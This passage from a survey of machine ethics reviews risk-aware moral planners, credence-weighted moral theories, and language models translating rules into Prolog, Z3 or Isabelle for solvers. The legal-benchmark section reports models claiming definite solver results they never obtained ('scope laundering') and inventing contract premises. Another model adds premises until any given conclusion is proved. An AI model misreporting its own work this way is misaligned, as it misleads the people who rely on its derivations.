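Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' data without their consent. If the library recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it, which raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The overall chance of passing is therefore 54% with a recommendation and 30% without. Recommending the book also creates a 5% chance that the other students find out.

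| What counts morally | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1) and others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1) and others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Passing (+1) and a rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In the last case, the two theories conflict. Recommending the book breaks the data rule in every outcome, so its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3. The program chooses to ignore the book as the less bad option.

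Recommending the book is certain to break the rule, so this case doesn't test how the program handles a small risk of breaking one. The third row reveals a weakness in the program, which compares the actions' expected utilities but doesn't account for the size of the difference. A difference of 0.01 therefore produces the same attacks as a large one.

Kolker and colleagues also let designers put some goods in a higher class, so that a holiday, for example, ranks above any number of apples. They warn that a good in the higher class then takes priority however small the chance of getting it. Huemer argues that this kind of priority leads to the same problems with risk as absolute rules.

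The program needs a complete set of outcomes, which Kolker and colleagues wrote by hand. Hansson advises looking for probable outcomes that would be hard to defend, but somebody has to think of them. The program can accept rough probabilities in words, on a scale where "probable" means 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

An explanation in this system resembles a conversation. A critic says that the robot should have withheld the penicillin, because then Ms Lee would not have had a reaction. The robot replies that withholding it was more likely to harm her, and that it would make the same choice again. It defends its decision by pointing to the probabilities the decision depended on, as people often do when their decisions turn out badly.

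### Planning over many steps

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the procedure from single actions to whole plans. A plan here specifies what to do in every situation and at every time that the agent might reach. Because the program compares whole plans, it takes account of the way that risks build up over a series of acts. It works in two stages, first searching for plans worth considering and then comparing them by hypothetical retrospection:

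1. Starting from the initial situation, the program explores the available actions and their possible results.
2. It works backwards from later times to estimate how well each plan does on every moral consideration, such as one person's welfare or whether anyone breaks the law.
3. It discards a plan if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one.
4. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle and it has no promising situations left to explore.
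5. For each remaining plan, it lists every way that events could unfold, with probabilities, and creates an argument from the end of each.
6. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that are open to attack, counting an outcome once for each moral theory that condemns it. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, called its non-acceptability.

The people responsible for the system can rank the moral theories or leave them equal. If a higher-ranked theory favours a plan, lower-ranked theories cannot be used to attack it.

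The test case is an old example from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the main experiment, a delivery of insulin arrives in 200 minutes, and the program plans in ten-minute steps. At each step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance of dying if he has taken hers. Hal has a 20% chance of being caught on the way to her house. He can also leave money, and a large sum has a 70% chance of covering the cost.

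| Moral theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and an absolute rule against stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule against stealing without compensation first, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

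Under the absolute rule in the fourth row, a plan is wrong if there is any chance that Hal steals. If the designers rank this rule equally with the other theories, it makes stealing harder to defend but does not prevent it, so the rule is no longer absolute in practice. If they ranked it first, it would rule out every plan with the slightest chance of theft, even if Hal was almost certain to die. The planner therefore lets people decide how much authority an absolute rule should have, but it does not solve the problem of absolute rules under risk.

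Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability falls part of the way back, from 0.237 to 0.147, when Hal can compensate Carla. But Carla's welfare also ranks lower in that run, which blocks some attacks on stealing, so some of the drop may be due to the ranking.

They say that the choice to steal matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk, but the margin is narrow. On their scale, stealing raises Hal's expected utility only from −10.21 to −8.93, because he may well die before he finds the insulin, and lowers Carla's from 0 to −1.10, for a combined gain of 0.18. A modest change in the invented probabilities could make waiting the better plan for the two of them together.

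The planner can also handle ordinary goals and limits. In two further runs, Hal had to obtain insulin within a fixed number of steps, and the program chose the plan within that limit that was best for Carla. All the runs took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The search explored 243 of them in the runs without a step limit, and 271 in a run with one. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory needed to grow exponentially, and recommend the program for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

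Someone must still specify every situation, action, probability and moral ranking. For example, Hal cannot telephone Carla or call an ambulance because neither action is in the model. The explanation for his choice would be that stealing the insulin was the most defensible plan, and it would include the outcomes in which stealing is hard to defend, such as those where he takes the insulin and dies anyway. A simple prohibition cannot express the possibility that even the best plan turns out to be indefensible.

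### Adjusting confidence in moral theories

Designers can give each moral theory a credence instead of ranking the theories. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the designers' confidence in the theory or the share of people who support it. The standard way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and add up the results.

Uncertainty creates a problem for strict rules, which designers often represent by giving violations very large negative scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

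| | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right room, so a theory with 1% of the credence has determined its choice. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They propose ranking actions by their median score, weighted by credence. The robot would then enter the left room, because the utilitarian score has almost all the weight.

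*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that credences should also depend on the situation. People usually state their moral preferences about simplified cases with known consequences. But a robot with little time or computing power may forecast consequences badly, so it should give less credence to a theory that depends on forecasts. Szabo and Modgil would also lower the credence of a rule in unusual situations that its writers did not foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park closed to vehicles.

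In their example, the firefighting robot is in a hospital in a blockaded country. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism has a reliability of only 0.1 for the left room because the robot's forecast about the blockade is unreliable. All other reliabilities are 1.

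Szabo and Modgil offer two ways to adjust the credences. Multiplying by reliability gives 0.06 and 0.4, which become about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling so that they add up to 1. Taking the smaller of credence and reliability gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The credences for the right room do not change.

With the second method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have made the same decision without the adjustment, because the original credences give the left room 0.6 and the right room 1.2.

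In another of their examples, the adjustment does reverse the decision, and the result is hard to accept. The robot now consults two versions of utilitarianism, which both prefer the left room:

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score from two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
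| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot chooses the right room, although it is worse under both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with either way of adjusting credences. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, individual departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the overall rate was lower for women because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the reversal is not necessarily a fault.

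The comparison shows how the reversal happens but does not justify it. Both theories' forecasts for the left room have a reliability of only 0.1, which might be a good reason to avoid that room. But rescaling returns the left room's credences to 0.6 and 0.4, so the low reliability has no effect on its total. The right room wins because the adjustment gives more weight to the theory that gives both rooms high scores.

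Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in either of these ways or that machines should. To use the method, designers would need credences, scores from different moral theories on a common scale, and a reliability value for every combination of theory and action. The reliability values are especially hard to supply, because a robot that cannot forecast the blockade may also be unable to tell how bad its forecast is. If the values are right, the robot can give a reason that a fixed rule would not provide: it saved the patient partly because its prediction about the insulin was unreliable.

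## Using language models to supply rules and facts

In nearly all the systems described so far, people wrote the rules, facts and numbers by hand. A language model can now do much of this work by translating ordinary text, such as a hospital policy or a patient's notes, into formal logic or code. This is called autoformalization. A solver then draws the conclusion. The solver's steps are as reliable as they would be in a hand-written program, but an error in the translation can make the conclusion wrong.

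### One rule and one case

Suppose a hospital's policy reads: "Do not give patients a drug they are allergic to unless a doctor has approved it in writing." Ms Lee's notes read: "Chest infection. Dr Shah has prescribed amoxicillin. Allergic to penicillin." To find out whether the robot may give her the amoxicillin, a language model could write this program in Prolog, a logic programming language:

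```
:- dynamic approved/2.
forbidden(D, P) :- allergic(P, D), \+ approved(D, P).
allergic(P, amoxicillin) :- allergic(P, penicillin).
allergic(lee, penicillin).
```

D stands for any drug and P for any patient. "\+" is Prolog's negation as failure, so the rule forbids a drug if the patient is allergic to it and Prolog cannot prove that a doctor approved it. The program takes shape like this:

1. The model chooses the predicates "forbidden", "allergic" and "approved". The opening line tells Prolog that "approved" is a real predicate even though the program lists no approvals.
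2. It translates the policy into the rule about forbidden drugs.
3. It adds a medical fact that neither text contains: amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so anyone allergic to penicillin is allergic to amoxicillin.
4. It translates the note about Ms Lee's allergy.
5. Prolog tries to prove "forbidden(amoxicillin, lee)". It derives the allergy, finds no approval and answers "true".

The model could make a mistake at any step before the last. If the robot may give any drug that the program doesn't forbid, the results would be:

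| Mistake in the translation | What Prolog does |
|---|---|
| A bracket is missing | Reports a syntax error |
| The opening line is missing | Reports that "approved" is undefined |
| The line about amoxicillin is missing | Answers "false", so the robot gives the drug |
| The model counts the prescription as written approval | Answers "false", so the robot gives the drug |
| The exception for approved drugs is missing | Answers "true", which is right for Ms Lee but wrong for a patient with an approval |

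Prolog catches only the mistakes that stop the program from running. The missing exception is especially hard to notice because the program gives the right answer in this case. Treating the prescription as approval may not be a mistake, since the policy is vague about what counts as approval.

### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 6,232 questions about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The questions are legal rather than moral, but they also require applying written rules to a case. The model receives the relevant rules and facts, then either answers directly or writes a Prolog program. Some of the prompts that ask for a program include examples of correct programs.

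The main results come from a subset of hard questions. The table gives the best score that any off-the-shelf model achieved with each method, leaving out versions of an open model that Dou and colleagues trained for these tasks:

| Task | Hard questions | Best score with Prolog | Best score answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a tax bill | 35 | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
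| Calculate a baggage fee | 80 | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 47.0 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Judge a claim about tax | 30 | 52.7 (Kimi K2) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 28 | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Answer a question about housing law | 78 | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The scores for the two calculations are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which average performance on each of the two possible answers so that a model can't score well by always giving the more common one. There are so few questions that only the difference on baggage fees is clearly too large to be due to chance.

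These scores are weak evidence about ordinary cases, because Dou and colleagues chose the hard questions from those where at least one of three leading models had failed when writing Prolog. The selection also favours direct answers, since it excludes questions that all three models reliably solved with Prolog, including any they would have got wrong when answering directly. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

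The baggage results depended heavily on examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 18.5 when it wrote programs without examples and 90.8 with them. A model may therefore need people to show it how to represent a domain before it can translate new cases reliably.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt:

- In housing law, the model applied the wrong rule in more than 93% of failures.
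- In tax calculations, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the wrong filing status (42% of failures with examples and 52% without).
- In baggage fees, most errors were numerical, such as a wrong threshold. Prolog does arithmetic correctly, but it calculates whatever formula the model has written.
- Programming bugs, which a solver is most likely to report, caused at most 7% of failures outside immigration. In immigration appeals they caused 42% with examples and 23% without.

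Across the benchmark, models failed to produce a usable answer more often when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly, but they gave fewer wrong answers. For a hospital robot, a program that crashes is safer than one that runs and gives a wrong answer, because the robot can respond to a crash by calling a nurse. The prompt for immigration cases includes code that prints "Lack of information" if the program calls an undefined predicate. This code would catch the missing opening line in Ms Lee's program but not the missing line about amoxicillin, because "allergic" would still have a definition.

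A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. Dou and colleagues published a reference program for every question, and a language model wrote most of these programs. They kept a program if it ran without errors and gave the right answer, but had experts check only a sample for missing conditions. A program with a missing exception could therefore pass the automatic test.

### Assumptions that a contract leaves out

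In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied a different difficulty, that legal texts leave out much of what readers need to interpret them. They used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a possible conclusion. A conclusion follows from a clause if the clause cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and contradicts it if they cannot both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral. Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, can test both conditions.

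One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, a reader must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The pair of clause and conclusion is therefore neutral. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset by this strict standard, 89 pairs that the original annotators had considered settled became neutral. Even then, their two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

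They compared three main methods. The model either classified the pair directly, translated it into logic and classified the formulas itself, or translated it and left the classification to Z3:

| Model | Direct answer | Model classifies the formulas | Z3 classifies the formulas | Unusable programs for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
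| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Translating into logic and then classifying the formulas helped only three of the five models, though Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. The solver Z3 did worse than the model's own classification every time, partly because many programs still didn't run after three rounds of repair.

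Z3 was better at rejecting conclusions that the clause did not support. When Claude answered directly, it wrongly treated a neutral conclusion as following from the clause in 20.3% of all cases. With Z3, this fell to 3.9%.

The prompt told the models to classify each pair by running the solver, but they sometimes reported a definite result without running it, when Z3 actually returned "neutral" for the formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when the unusable programs are excluded. A model may reach a better answer this way, perhaps because it uses the meanings of predicate names that Z3 treats as arbitrary symbols. But the answer then has no derivation, so a designer who wants a proof has to run the solver separately.

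The model also invented premises in its translations. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The model added permissions and a "survival clause" (a term that keeps duties in force after a contract ends), neither of which the text supported. A solver will use any invented premise and can expose it only if it conflicts with something else in the program.

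### Choosing a logic

The designer also has to choose which logic the model translates into. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, compared ordinary first-order logic with three deontic logics: the standard system, a dyadic logic that ranks worlds from better to worse, and Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations. They used 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. Their system works as follows:

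1. A language model translates the argument into the chosen logic.
2. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the syntax and whether the premises contradict each other, since a contradiction would prove anything.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced a valid explanation for 77.67% of the arguments. Standard deontic logic includes the rule that whatever is a duty is also permitted, while first-order logic needs an extra axiom for it. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors and did best on commonsense arguments, but the deontic logics did better on ethical ones. Both models tested, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, are now old.

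One argument concludes that you ought to treat a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. According to the original explanation, the refusal isn't autonomous, which cancels the reason not to treat and leaves the reason to treat. Isabelle could not derive a duty to treat from this, so GPT-4o added a premise. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the premise was that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. In first-order logic, it was an exception to the rule that a refusal is a reason not to treat.

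Here the solver detects a gap that a reader might easily miss, and anyone can read the premise added to fill it. But the model is given the conclusion it has to reach and can add premises until the proof succeeds. It could probably support the opposite conclusion in the same way, for instance by adding that doctors must respect every refusal. The 77.67% therefore measures how often the model found premises sufficient for a given conclusion, whether or not they were true.

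### Why a consistent argument can be wrong

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used the Z3 solver to check moral dilemmas that a language model had extracted from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. The model wrote each of the 185 dilemmas as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3 then checked whether the agent could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed.

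In the example of Ms Lee's sedative, s means that she takes the sedative and v means that the robot tells her it is a vitamin. The premise P is s → v, because she will take it only if the robot says it is a vitamin. D₁ is s, the duty to see that she takes it, and D₂ is ¬v, the duty not to deceive her.

| Check | Result for Ms Lee |
|---|---|
| P and D₁ can both be true | Pass: the robot lies and she takes the sedative |
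| P and D₂ can both be true | Pass: the robot is honest and she goes without |
| P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true | Pass: the robot cannot fulfil both duties |

One can argue for lying from P and D₁, or for honesty from P and D₂. Each pair of premises is consistent, so a consistency check cannot determine which argument is right. A sound argument also needs true premises, and P may be false. If a nurse could persuade Ms Lee to take the sedative by explaining what it is for, there would be no dilemma, but Z3 would still report one because it checks only the formulas.

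De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their check applies to the encoding, not the story, and that it confirms a conflict without resolving it. The encoding also treats each duty as absolute, so it cannot express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. They suggest fixing this with soft constraints, which can carry different weights, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

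The main experiment involved another kind of consistency, whether a model gives the same verdict when the options appear in a different order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model to argue about the 156 dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. They then tested it on other moral questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
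|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The study covers one small model, but one counterexample is enough to show that more consistent verdicts are not always better.

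### Principles in ordinary language

The other current way to give an AI system explicit principles is to write them in ordinary language and let the system interpret them. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. No solver can run the document, so the "formal framework" described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is formal only in the sense of being official. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), the approach resembles that of Anthropic, which guides its models with a written "constitution".

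In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to work out what people want. A chain of command still determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. Users direct the model within developers' limits, and developers work within OpenAI's.

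OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". A document in ordinary language has its greatest advantage over a logic program in these situations. For example, a language model that values honesty can work out that a white version of Ms Lee's blue sedative might mislead her, even if nobody has listed colour as morally relevant.

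The drawback is that nobody can formally prove that a model will follow the Spec. A model checker can examine every state of a small program, but OpenAI can test its models on only a sample of the situations they might meet. A model can cite the Spec to justify an answer, but the citation doesn't show that the answer follows logically from the Spec, and the explanation may not reflect what caused the answer. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and 凤凰网 reports that, according to the company, current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A logic program, by contrast, applies its rules as soon as somebody installs them.

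Stating principles in ordinary language doesn't settle conflicts between them either. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the spec's new examples for having "overdetermined answers", meaning there is more than enough reason for the right answer. Such examples do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. GenEth's driving principle had a similar weakness, because in none of its training cases did staying in lane conflict with somebody's safety.

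### Whether the hybrid design still needs complete knowledge

Combining a language model with a solver moves most of the complete-knowledge assumption into the translation, where it is easier to satisfy but harder to notice. Designers no longer have to name every relevant feature in advance, because the model can create a new predicate when a case needs one. It might, for example, add a rule about drug interactions, which the earlier penicillin program lacked. Without that rule, the solver will still permit a dangerous combination. The model can't supply unrecorded facts about Ms Lee, such as another medicine she takes at home, though it could be used to ask about them.

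How much people can check depends on when the translation is done. Dou and colleagues considered translating each law once and reusing the result, but chose to translate it again for every question, so that a mistake would affect only one case and the system could keep up with changes in the law. For a hospital with a few stable policies, translating each policy once seems better. Experts could check the translation line by line, and engineers could verify it before the robot used it. The model would then translate only the facts of each new case.

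Wang and colleagues propose a way to direct people's attention to the facts that matter. When a conclusion doesn't follow, the solver can look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and a lawyer can decide whether to accept them. If Ms Lee's program lacked the line about amoxicillin, the solver could prompt a nurse to confirm whether someone allergic to penicillin is also allergic to amoxicillin. This requires a solver that can return "unknown", since Prolog would return that the drug is not forbidden. The method also helps only when information is missing. If the language model has wrongly recorded that a doctor approved the amoxicillin, the solver reaches a definite answer and doesn't prompt the nurse.
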